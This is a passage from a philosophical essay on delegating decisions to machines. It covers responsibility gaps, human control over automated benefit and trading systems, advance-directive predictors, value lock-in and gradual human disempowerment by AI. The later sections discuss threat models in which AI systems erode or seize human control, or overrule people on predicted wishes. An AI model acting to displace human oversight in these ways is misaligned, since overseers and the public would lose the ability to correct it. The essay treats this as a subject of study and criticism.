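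Other results suggest only that delegation did no harm. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), participants delegated about 41% of their decisions to a language model when the people they were dealing with could not tell. Payoffs were about the same as when everyone knew they were dealing with a person. When people knew they faced a language model, they treated it no less generously if someone had chosen to delegate to it than if it had taken over at random. Advice can also lead people to behave better, as the altruistic advice did in Landes and colleagues' experiments.

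Machines' obedience could help honest people as well as cheats. In the die-roll game, human and machine agents nearly always complied when a principal asked for honest reports. A plumber who knows he will be short of money in January could tell his accounting software in April to declare every payment, including cash. He could still cancel the instruction when the tax bill arrived, but he would then have to tell the software explicitly to leave something out.

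## Who answers for a delegated decision, and who controls it?

Participants who turned a dial towards profit may have felt that the program did the cheating. That was a weak excuse, because they could guess what the program would do and wanted the money. The excuse is much stronger when nobody expected or wanted the result.

Suppose Marta applies to the benefits office for help with her rent. She lives in a hostel where the post never arrives, so she doesn't answer the letter the office sends. The office's system has learned from thousands of old claims that people who don't answer have usually stopped needing the money. It rejects her claim, an official approves the rejection without reading it, and she loses her room. No engineer programmed the system to treat silence this way, and the office's manager didn't know that it did. Who should apologise to Marta, and who could have prevented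 this?

### The case for blaming nobody

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody answers for a delegated decision. A responsibility gap is a harm that a machine causes and for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
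2. The people who might be responsible for what a machine does are its makers and its operators.
3. When a machine learns as it works, neither group can predict or control everything it does.
4. So for some of what it does, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

With older devices, people can use the instructions to decide who is to blame. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is at fault, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault. No manual, however, can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Its makers may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but the lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors on the way.

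Having a person check every result would often defeat the purpose of delegating the decision. Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist could check each diagnosis, nobody would need the system. The benefits office relies on its system for much the same reason.

The weak point is the premise about control. The programmers of the cancer system could not predict which patients it would misdiagnose. But they decided that it should err towards finding cancer in healthy people rather than missing it in sick ones, so they controlled what kind of mistake it would make. Matthias thinks they did the best they could and do not deserve blame, which seems right, because they chose well. If they had made the opposite choice to save money on follow-up tests, most people would blame them for the deaths, even though they could not have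 known who would die. Most people would also blame a firm that sold ladders knowing that one in a hundred would break, even if it could not tell which customers would fall.

That leaves a narrower gap, for harms that follow from risks people took openly and with good reason. Such harms are not new. When a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, her signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames her and, as Matthias says, society bears the loss. Marta's case looks different because someone could easily have asked what the system did with people who never wrote back.

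### Who might fill the gap

One reply is that responsibility stays with whoever decides to use the machine. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes Ezio Di Nucci's version, in which hospital managers have to divide a budget among treatments for different illnesses. They would be responsible for the result if they divided the budget themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why they should be less responsible if they let a machine do it. The manufacturer may share the blame for a fault, but that does not reduce the managers' blame.

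On this view, the office cannot just tell Marta that the system refused her. It should answer for using a system that nobody had tested on people without post. It is less clear that anyone there is responsible for misjudging Marta's needs, since nobody judged them. Danaher makes a similar point about two farmers who ask an arbitrator to settle a quarrel over a field. They may be right to ask him, even if he then divides the field badly.

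Another reply is that many people share the responsibility. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, contributing to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and a failure to follow up reports of accidents as causes. Any one of these might have been harmless without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. People can still be responsible in such a case, since many of those involved could have acted differently. But when each person bears only a little of the responsibility, each may find it easy to wait for someone else to apologise.

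People can also take on responsibility. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she knew she was relying on chance and that others would hold her responsible for the result. The office could similarly announce, before switching the system on, that it would answer for every refusal. How much that would achieve depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Danaher cites a European Commission report on driverless cars that distinguishes five responsibility gaps, which are applied here to Marta's case.

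| Gap | What Marta would lack | Could the office fill it by agreeing to? |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone to explain publicly what happened | Yes, if anyone can find out |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | No |
| Compensation | Someone to pay for what she lost | Yes |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to prevent the next case | Yes |
| Virtue | Someone who tries to become the kind of person who takes responsibility for machines | Only partly, since a rule can't create the disposition |

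Volunteering to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it. If a kind official who had nothing to do with the refusal says "blame me", Marta has no more reason to resent him than before. But she can still get an explanation, some money and a promise of repair, even if Matthias is right that nobody is at fault.

Daniel Tigard, whose view Danaher also describes, denies that there is a gap. If someone is responsible, nothing is missing, and if nobody is, it is a mistake to demand someone to blame. But it makes sense for Marta to look hard for someone responsible before she gives up, because people chose the system and could have chosen differently. Tigard's answer would be a good one if lightning had struck the hostel. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that such disputes partly repeat an older one about how much weight to give attitudes like resentment.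 Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about whom Marta may resent will see a larger gap than someone who thinks it is mainly about who owes her an explanation.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher thinks we should welcome some responsibility gaps, while most people in this debate want to close them or show that they don't exist. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which moral obligations or values conflict and a person has to sacrifice one of them whatever she does. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients may choose sensibly and still feel that she failed the other. The feeling is logically consistent with her choice, just as someone who goes to Aruba instead of New York can enjoy the trip and still be sorry to miss New York.

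People cope with tragic choices by pretending there is no conflict, by passing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the result. Passing the choice on can just move the distress to that person. Facebook's content moderators look at traumatising material so that other people don't have to, and many reportedly find the work very hard to bear. As far as anyone can tell, machines don't suffer. Danaher concludes that delegating a tragic choice to a machine can spare everyone that distress, as long as people don't insist that some human answer for it. He restricts this to reliable systems and tragic choices, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to choose.

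He mentions government services as a place where such choices are common, so the benefits office is a fair test. Suppose its fund can cover only one more payment this month. A father is about to lose his flat, and a pensioner's boiler has broken in January. Whoever chooses between them will turn away someone with a good claim and may remember it for years. If a reliable system chooses instead and nobody looks for someone to blame, an official is less troubled and the families are no worse off.

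Marta's case, by contrast, had a right answer, and the office missed it. She needed the money, the fund existed to help people like her, and the system misread her silence. But applicants get the same letter for both kinds of refusal. Danaher suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be better for tragic choices, because nobody has to see what it traded away. The same opacity can make a plain mistake look like a tragic choice. Danaher also says that people should discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it. That would help with a whole category of decisions, but Marta's claim belonged to a category that contained both tragic choices and easy ones.

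Somebody also set the fund's budget. In a philosophers' example, a captain tells Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will be shot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, report Frances Kamm's view that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, who set up the choice. If councillors halve the hardship fund, they likewise set up the choice between the flat and the boiler. Sparing the official who has to make that choice would be kind, but it would not excuse the councillors.

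When a choice is evenly balanced, the office could draw lots, which would relieve the official just as well and could not secretly favour anyone. Danaher accepts this but thinks that many choices involve too many considerations, too unevenly balanced, for a lottery. He may be right, but the more a choice depends on weighing considerations well, the more room there is to weigh them badly, and the more reason a refused family has to ask who weighed them.

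### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are more interested in preventing gaps in responsibility. They propose two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. A person's presence is not enough, since her whole job may be to press a button when a light comes on. Control in their sense requires more than effective influence, because someone must also be ready to answer for the results.

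The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change to match if those reasons or facts were different. They illustrate the idea with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

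The office's system has made the same sort of mistake. It should respond to need, but it is responding to whether the person answered the letter. That may be a good guide to need in most claims, just as snow was a good guide to wolves, so a high accuracy score would not reveal the problem. A better test would be to take a hundred old claims, change only whether the person had answered, and see how many decisions changed.

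The reasons a system must track may be those of designers or lawmakers rather than the official at the desk, and it is a good thing if an official cannot get the system to favour his cousin. Tracking also does not guarantee a good outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They say her weapon meets both conditions, even though she is a criminal. Similarly, a council that wanted to save money by refusing people unlikely to appeal could have a system under excellent human control.

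Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who could not drive properly when he crashed but whose responsibility traces back to his choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases involving many people and a machine.

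The same person needs to have both kinds of understanding. In one of their examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. This leaves a gap in responsibility even though everyone means well. At the benefits office, an engineer at the software company may know that the system gives a lot of weight to unanswered letters, but assume that officials read every refusal. The manager knows that she answers for refusals, but believes that the system measures need. A short conversation between them might have let Marta keep her room.

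The problem can be fixed without a cleverer system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a car that cannot cope safely with cyclists could have its own lane. The office could telephone people at the hostel instead of using the system to interpret their silence. It could also train its managers properly, since making someone formally answerable for a system does little if nobody has explained it to them.

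Tracing is a modest requirement, though. If the director of the office understands the system and accepts that she will answer for it, she satisfies the condition for all ten thousand decisions without reading any of them. That may be enough to make it fair to blame her, but it doesn't give her much influence over what happens to Marta.

### Blame without control

Tom, the official who approved the decision to refuse Marta, is in a worse position than the director. He had the authority to overrule the system but hardly any time to use it. When a local paper reports that Marta has lost her home, the office can truthfully say that a human signed the decision.

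Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this position the "moral crumple zone" after studying several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. In a moral crumple zone, people wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over what an automated system did. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator, as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains.

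People like Tom often fail to step in, and not always through laziness. One of the Therac-25's operators testified that she had got used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern patients' safety. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had an advanced system for tracking aircraft, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military plane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly but did not challenge the *Vincennes*, because their captains thought its system had given the crew information that they themselves lacked. Tom is unlikely to do better than experienced officers who had already identified the plane correctly.

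Tom may still deserve some blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who work with automated systems have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who never checks, and later finds that he can't avoid a collision with the controls he has, may be responsible for putting himself in that position. Tom could have told his manager in the first week that nobody can judge a claim in the time he had. But by the same argument, designers have a duty to make such checks possible. And if Tom did complain and his manager ignored him, most of the blame moves to her.

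Sacking Tom would also leave the system exactly as it was. His successor would sign the next refusal just as quickly.

### Who sets the default values

The people with the most control may be people Marta never hears of. Suppose the office's system makes 400 mistakes in 10,000 claims. Depending on where the cut-off is set, it could wrongly refuse 300 families and wrongly pay 100, or wrongly refuse 100 and wrongly pay 300. Both settings are equally accurate, so somebody has to decide whether it is worse to turn away a family in need or to pay one that isn't. If the office keeps the software's default setting, an engineer has made that decision, though most people would expect an elected council to make it.

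Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives a similar example of a bank's loan system that protects the bank from risk and so turns away some people who would have repaid. She also discusses a case in which hidden values became embarrassingly visible. In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator was adding hidden instructions to users' requests to make the people in its pictures more diverse. When asked for people in German army uniforms from 1943, it produced a racially mixed group. A Google executive said the company's tuning had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

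Everybody could see that the soldiers were wrong, but a default in a chatbot's moral advice would be much harder to spot. Some developers publish a document, called a constitution or specification, that sets out how their models should behave. Suppose one of these included a rule that the model should encourage users who ask about a family quarrel to make peace, unless there are signs of abuse. Ben, who asked a chatbot whether to forgive his brother, would never have read that rule.

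Under the rule, the model would encourage peace by default and make an exception for abuse, but not for a long history of small cruelties. The model would still have to judge what counts as a sign of abuse. Ben would still decide whether to forgive, ask for the opposite case, or send anything, so he would keep his authority and a good deal of control. But if a million people asked about such quarrels and the rule tipped one in fifty towards making peace, the developer would have influenced 20,000 families. A priest who urged his parishioners to forgive could hardly reach so many, and they could argue with him in person after the service.

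Publishing the rule would help because people could object to it, but it would not show that the model follows the rule. Google did not intend the pictures Gemini produced, and Susienka takes them as evidence that a system can carry its makers' values to extremes they never meant.

The test suggested for the investor's trading agent also helps us decide whether moral power passes to the machine or to its maker. We ask whose change of mind would change the result. If the developer could change the model's advice by replacing the rule about quarrels, the developer has control, however independent the model seems. If the office could move the cut-off, the office also has control, and cannot blame the engineer for a setting it never looked at. Sometimes nobody's change of mind would make a difference because nobody knows that a pattern exists, as with Marta's unanswered letter. Until someone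 notices the pattern, the machine controls the outcome and no person does. The machine still has no authority, and few philosophers think that present systems are moral agents who could answer for anything.

Control over a delegated decision passes to the machine's maker more often than people imply when they talk about autonomous machines, and responsibility doesn't always pass with it. Marta has never dealt with the software company and cannot vote out its directors. Ben can stop using his chatbot, but he would first have to suspect that its advice contained something he didn't like.

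### A correct refusal

Now suppose the system correctly refuses another applicant, Josef, who earns slightly more than the limit, as any competent official would have done. On Susienka's view he may still have a complaint, because her argument about high-stakes decisions covers what citizens owe one another as well as what judges and doctors owe.

Susienka begins from Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect that people are owed simply as human moral agents. When a court sends a man to prison for life, he is entitled to a decision by someone who appreciates what it will mean for him. That person has to make the judgment their own and feel its seriousness, which Susienka calls bearing the moral weight. An AI system cannot do this, because it isn't aware of itself and shares none of our vulnerability. Someone who merely reads out the system's conclusion doesn't do it either.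 A man sentenced in either way has lost something he was owed, even if the sentence is right and everyone knows who would be liable if it were wrong.

Susienka thinks people who hand over a decision lose something too. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to one defendant after another has reason to keep asking whether the law is just. If a system applies it, nobody has to face that question in the courtroom. She fears that citizens who delegate many such decisions will stop feeling responsible for their society.

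Her complaint that machines judge by statistics is less persuasive. She says she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me", but doctors also rely on what happened to similar patients, and a judge who ignored all evidence about similar offenders would not obviously be more respectful. A better complaint is that a person can notice when a case differs from those it is compared with, as someone who had met Marta might have done.

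A harder problem is that human decisions can seriously harm other people. If officials wrongly refuse 500 families and the system would wrongly refuse 100, then insisting on human decisions leaves 400 more families without help so that everyone can have the respect of a human judgment. Many of those 400 would probably rather have help with the rent than a decision made by a human. It also seems odd to call a procedure respectful if the people it is meant to respect would vote against it.

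Susienka could answer that dignity shouldn't be weighed as one benefit among others, and that people who accept machine judges because human ones are careless have been given a poor set of options. She would rather improve the human judges. She also claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to debate which ones. This limit makes her position easier to accept, but leaves open what to do while human judges are still careless. I think her argument is strongest for criminal sentences, where the state deliberately does something terrible to a person, and weaker for a hardship fund, where delay and error cause most of the harm.

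Susienka and Danaher also seem to disagree about the official who lies awake. Danaher counts the official's distress as a burden that a machine could remove, while Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". Their views may be closer than they seem, because Danaher's worry is partly about blame. An official could take the choice between the flat and the boiler seriously, and tell the pensioner herself, without being blamed for it. But she would still lose sleep, and Susienka thinks that distress is part of what the pensioner is owed.

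Susienka doubts the obvious compromise, in which the machine proposes and a person signs, because the signer will be under pressure to agree and overruling the machine takes the time it was supposed to save. Tom is a good example. The office might do better to let the system approve claims but never refuse them. If it could safely approve seven thousand of the ten thousand, officials would have three thousand left to read, and every refusal would come from someone who had thought about the claim. Officials would have to avoid assuming that anyone the system hadn't approved was hiding something.

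### Making decisions open to challenge

A person can challenge a decision only if she knows roughly why it went against her. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that judges relied on its scores without fully understanding how it calculated them, partly because the method was a commercial secret. This makes it hard for defendants to dispute their scores.

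The EU's data protection law supports something like a right to an explanation, though people disagree about what sort of explanation is appropriate. For Marta, "You did not answer our letter of 3 March" would be enough, because she could reply that she never got it, whereas a technical account of the system or a score of 0.31 would be useless. She would then need to reach someone with the authority and time to reverse the decision before she lost her room.

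Outside inspection of these systems could help with faults that no single claimant can see. Susienka largely supports this, but points out that most people would have to rely on watchdogs or regulators to interpret the findings, and that a system which keeps learning may have changed by the time they report. Inspectors would therefore need to return. They should also be able to question the cut-off itself, as well as whether the system applied it correctly, because a family may accept that the office followed its rules and still think the rules are cruel.

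For losses that were nobody's fault, Danaher suggests social insurance funds, which would pay people without requiring proof that someone was to blame. That would be quicker for Marta than a lawsuit, but the office could more easily leave the problem unfixed unless each payment prompted an investigation.

Appeals have a similar limit. If Marta wins hers, she gets her money, but the system will keep refusing her neighbours until somebody notices that several successful appeals came from the same address. The people a system treats worst may also be the least likely to appeal. Marta, for example, might miss the notice of her right to appeal, which the office would presumably send by post.

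## What changes when machines act beyond human reach, speed and lifespan?

An official who misjudges people can harm only those whose claims she handles, and only until she retires. The system that refused Marta could treat silence as a reason for refusal in every town in the country at once, and could continue after everyone who installed it had died.

In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that traditional ethics doesn't suit action on this scale. A rule such as "Love thy neighbor as thyself" assumes that the person who acts and the person affected live at the same time and deal with each other. People needed good will and some experience to know what to do, but no science, and nobody blamed them for the distant effects of acts they had thought through carefully. They could hold this view because they believed that nothing they did to the soil or the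 sea would last.

In Jonas's view, modern technology extended the effects of human action to people far away and long afterwards. These effects accumulate, so each generation has to act in conditions that earlier ones altered. He concluded that people have a duty to find out what their actions will do, and to hold back when they can't, because their power to act has outgrown their ability to foresee the results. His new imperative was to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed it to public policy more than to private conduct, and worried that governments answer only to people who already exist, because "the unborn are powerless".

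Jonas had ecological damage, longer lives and genetic engineering in mind, not software. He also exaggerates how new the problem is. Landowners have long tried to control what their great-grandchildren do with the family estate, and courts had to develop rules to limit them. But a dead landowner needed living people to carry out his wishes, and they could lose interest, whereas a machine could keep following his instructions without them.

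Waelbers (2009), in *Technological delegation*, uses the term "dissociated technological delegation" for entrusting a task to an artefact in order to affect others at a greater distance and over a longer time. One of her examples is a single-track railway bridge that engineers built about a century ago between the south of the Netherlands and the Ruhr area in Germany. A single track was enough then, and the line brought the region growth. The bridge now often causes delays for people born long after the engineers chose a single track, but replacing it would stop the trains for so long that it is virtually impossible.

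It seems unfair to blame the engineers. According to Waelbers, the usual theories hold a person responsible only if she acted herself, acted freely, and could have known both the relevant facts and the moral norms, and this kind of delegation makes all four conditions hard to meet. She would focus less on whom to blame afterwards and more on whether people tried beforehand to imagine what might happen. In another of her examples, a city blocks through traffic in a wealthy neighbourhood and drivers detour through a poorer one, where more children then die in accidents. Nobody foresaw the deaths, but someone could have considered beforehand where the traffic would go.

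Distance also weakens people's feelings about what they do. A teacher who hates telling a hardworking student about a bad mark in person may feel little when she types the same mark next to an anonymous number. Waelbers argues that distance affects people's motivation but not their responsibility, just as a lie told by telephone is no more excusable than one told face to face.

### Twenty thousand decisions a day

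Software is usually easier to change than a bridge, so people who run a large software system may have a lot of power over it even when they see little of what it does.

Suppose a national agency takes over hardship claims from local offices, and its system decides 20,000 a day. Each day, an official named Irene reads 100 of the decisions, chosen at random. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the system makes 200 mistakes a day, and Irene's sample contains one on average. The chance that her sample contains no mistakes is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so she will find nothing wrong on more than one day in three.

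After a month, Irene will have read about 2,000 claims and found around 20 mistakes, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. Patterns are harder to find. Suppose that 40 of the 200 daily mistakes concern people who, like Marta, never received a letter. Irene will see one of these every five working days on average, so it will typically take her about ten working days to see two. By then the system will have made the same mistake 400 times, and she still has to recognise what the two cases have in common. Reading faster would hardly help, because the system decides another 200 claims for every one she reads.

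Without the system, the agency would need 200 officials to read 100 claims each. If the director wanted them to stop treating silence as a reason for refusal, she would have to persuade all 200, and some would forget, misunderstand or disagree. With the system, she can change one rule, and the change will apply to all 20,000 claims the next day. The people at the agency have lost power over individual cases but gained power over policy.

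They have not gained it equally, though. The 200 officials used to hold power over cases, and much of it has passed through the machine to the director, who sets policy, or to whoever writes the rules for her. This could be good for claimants, since the director could end 40 wrongful refusals a day with one afternoon's work. But a cruel rule used to need 200 people to carry it out, and some would have complied only partly, as the human agents in the tax experiment did when they cheated less than their principals wanted.

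A careless rule would also affect many claims before anyone noticed. If a change raised the error rate from 1% to 3%, the system would make 400 extra mistakes a day. Irene would then find three mistakes a day on average, but even at the old rate she would find three or more about one day in thirteen, so she could not conclude from one bad sample that anything had changed. The agency could protect claimants better by testing each new rule on old claims before using it. It could also give Irene samples of only refusals, or only people who never replied, because she would find a pattern much sooner where the mistakes are concentrated.

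### Binding a later person

Machines can also act for people who can no longer decide, or who do not trust themselves to decide well later. In what psychiatrists call a "Ulysses contract," a patient who is well agrees to treatment she expects to refuse when she is ill.

Priya has bipolar disorder, and during a manic episode she once gave away most of her savings. When she is well, she tells a banking assistant to block any transfer over £500 for a week if her sleep, messages and spending suggest that she is becoming manic, and to ignore her protests. If she is manic, the assistant extends her agency by carrying out a decision she made when she could think clearly. But she might show the same signs because she is in love, and want to lend £600 to a man her friends dislike. The loan may be unwise, but she has every right to make it, and the assistant would be stopping her.

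Priya can revise the instruction when she is well. But if the assistant also judges whether she is well, it decides whether anyone may overrule it. She would be safer leaving that judgment to her doctor or her sister, and having the arrangement expire every year unless she renews it.

In an advance directive, a person states what medical treatment she would want if she could no longer decide. Many people never write one, and those who do can't anticipate everything, so relatives often have to guess. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) found that people deciding for patients correctly predicted the patients' wishes about 68% of the time. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate what a patient wants from the preferences of similar people. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version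 that would use a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writing.

Suppose Walter has a severe stroke, and a predictor puts the chance that he would refuse a feeding tube at 80%. If he had written a directive refusing one, he would have used his authority to decide. The prediction is only evidence of how he would have used it, so his daughter may reasonably set it aside if he told her last month that he had changed his mind. The prediction would have more authority if Walter had signed a document asking doctors to follow it. But then he would have delegated the decision without knowing the answer, and he could no longer object to it.

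Even a clear directive can bind someone who has changed. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who seemed to enjoy her days. He supposed that she had earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness, and thought doctors should respect it because people are entitled to shape their lives as a whole. Rebecca Dresser objected that this gives too little weight to the present interests of a woman who no longer holds the values behind the document. A predictor trained on Margo's old letters would tell doctors more accurately what she used to want, but it would not settle how much those earlier wishes should count.

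The founder's fifty-year trust extends her agency, since her money keeps going to causes she chose, but it also binds other people. It doesn't displace her grandchildren just because they would have spent the money differently, if it was never theirs. But if the fund starts with £10 million and grows by 3% a year after paying its grants, it will be worth about £44 million after fifty years. Suppose it buys half the houses in a small town. The tenants would then be subject to the founder's judgments after her death, as interpreted by a machine that none of them chose.

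| | Extends the earlier person's agency if | Displaces a later person if | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's spending block | It stops her only when she is manic | It mistakes happiness for mania | Priya when well, or someone she names |
| Walter's predictor | It reflects what he would have decided | He has changed since he wrote what it learned from | His daughter or a court, but not Walter |
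| The founder's trust | It applies her values as she would have | It governs people who never agreed to it | Nobody, unless she or the law provides for it |

Courts can sometimes change a charity's purposes when those purposes become impossible to carry out. Human trustees also retire, and their successors bring different opinions. Jonas valued this sort of renewal. He feared that if people stopped dying, there would be no place for newcomers, who see the world "for the first time and with new eyes". A machine trustee that never retires creates the same problem even if people still die. The founder could restore some of this renewal by having a new panel, including tenants and grant recipients, review her instructions every ten years.

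### What people would want on reflection

The founder might hope to avoid the problem by telling the system to do what she would want if she were still alive and still learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made a similar but much more ambitious proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He describes someone who chooses box A because she thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so in a sense she wants B. Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity wants in that sense.

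Under this proposal, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to bring one about. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the general approach indirect normativity. A machine's makers give it a way of finding out which values to follow, rather than a list of values. They could, for example, tell it to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is.

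Asking a machine to work out what people would value on reflection is attractive because their present values contain mistakes. If a well-meaning founder in 1750 had left a machine a list of his values, it might still be defending slavery. A machine told to work out what he would have thought on reflection could have reached a better view, and so could one that served all of humanity.

Nobody can check what the founder would have thought after another fifty years of reading and argument, whereas anyone can check the diamond case by opening the boxes. The answer might also depend on how the machine models those years. If she loses a son in the simulation before hearing an argument for forgiveness, she may end up with different values than if she hears the argument first, and neither result is obviously more hers. Extrapolating for billions of people adds further choices, such as whether to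 include children and how much agreement is enough.

Even if a machine correctly predicted what people would want on reflection, its prediction would not have the authority of their own decision. A man who borrows his neighbour's ladder, rightly believing that she would have agreed, still does not have her permission. This hardly matters for a ladder, but a machine that overruled a living population on the basis of such a prediction would be taking control from people who could speak for themselves. The prediction would be much less troubling as advice, which they could consider and reject.

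William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), uses "value lock-in" for an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. Giving machines a fixed list of values is the obvious danger. A procedure for reflecting on values leaves room for moral progress, but it could lock in a poor definition of "reflection", and people might be unable to correct the procedure once they had given it enough power.

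Lock-in isn't always bad. Few people would want a country to make it easy to bring back slavery, and many constitutions protect some rights from ordinary majorities, though later citizens can usually amend or replace the constitution. Jonas's own imperative is meant to bind every future generation, but much of what it protects is the continued existence of people who can ask moral questions. A rule that keeps later people able to judge and change things is much easier to justify than one that settles their questions for them. But people would disagree about what counts as "genuine" human life, so it would be rash to give a machine a permanent answer.

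### Do individual gains add up?

Suppose all these arrangements work well. Priya keeps her savings, the agency makes fewer mistakes than its officials did, and Ana's suppliers treat their workers better. People in general could still end up with less influence over the world they share.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that people could gradually lose influence over economies, cultures and states, even if no AI system seizes power and there is no sudden jump in what AI can do. They call this "gradual disempowerment". They argue that these systems serve people partly because of explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because the systems need people to work in them. A government that depends on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI replaces that labour, the reason becomes weaker, and so do some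 of the threats people can make, such as going on strike.

Each replacement of people by machines may be sensible by itself. A hospital that automates its billing saves money, and nobody loses much. But losses of human influence in one area can add to losses in another, because economic power affects politics and culture, which in turn affect the economy. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose their influence and be effectively unable to regain it.

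Sharma and colleagues connect this with the individual chatbot conversations they studied. If people working with AI produce things much faster, but those things fit their values less well than their unaided work would, they might outcompete people working alone. More and more important work would then fail to reflect what people value. As machines displaced people from these roles, the remaining people would have fewer ways to act on their values, however good their judgment was.

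*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. The British monarch, for example, still assents to every Act of Parliament but does not decide what it contains. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if there is also no realistic way to restore that influence. This high standard suggests examining both how much people have handed over to machines and whether they could take it back.

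*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, offers some of the most detailed objections. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned. As long as people had the money, they would also decide what culture to pay for. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would be few enough to coordinate. If their AI systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what their users intended, the systems could warn these leaders that they were about to lose control.

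According to the notes, aligned AI disempowering everyone is far less likely than either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The estimate of about ten times less likely is a guess based on no data, but the argument behind it is fairly strong against the claim that all of humanity would lose power. It is less comforting to anyone outside the small group. A woman with no job, no shares and a vote that politicians can safely ignore has lost most of her influence, and knowing that the people who gained it are human would not help her much. The director who replaced 200 officials with one rule is a small example of this concentration of power.

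The notes also argue that handing decisions to AI isn't bad in itself, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might improve their effective control over what happens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A passenger can control where a taxi goes without touching the wheel, but only if the driver would turn round when she changed her mind and she knows the city well enough to notice if he didn't.

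Another objection, that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, holds only for problems they can see. Waelbers cites David Collingridge's observation that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, when the technology is easy to change, and hard to undo later, when they are clear. Builders put asbestos in walls for decades before people understood that it caused cancer, and removing it is taking decades more. Gradual disempowerment could be worse, because part of what people lose is their means of responding.

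Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts like this one leave out the people who would resist a slide towards catastrophe. They describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. He also expects major upheaval before powerful AI arrives, caused by the belief that it is coming, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

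Jedlička is surely right that people would not all accept disempowerment quietly. But opposition works best while opponents have something to withhold. Dockers can stop a port if its cranes need drivers, but they are much weaker once the port has automated the cranes. So the timing of resistance may matter more than whether it happens. His argument gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that it is, and the argument doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

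### When honesty becomes easy to exploit

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, by the economists Ao and Wu (2026), uses a simpler model to show how a machine could leave fewer people who want to behave well, even as it helps people do so. In the model, people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once. In the paper's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

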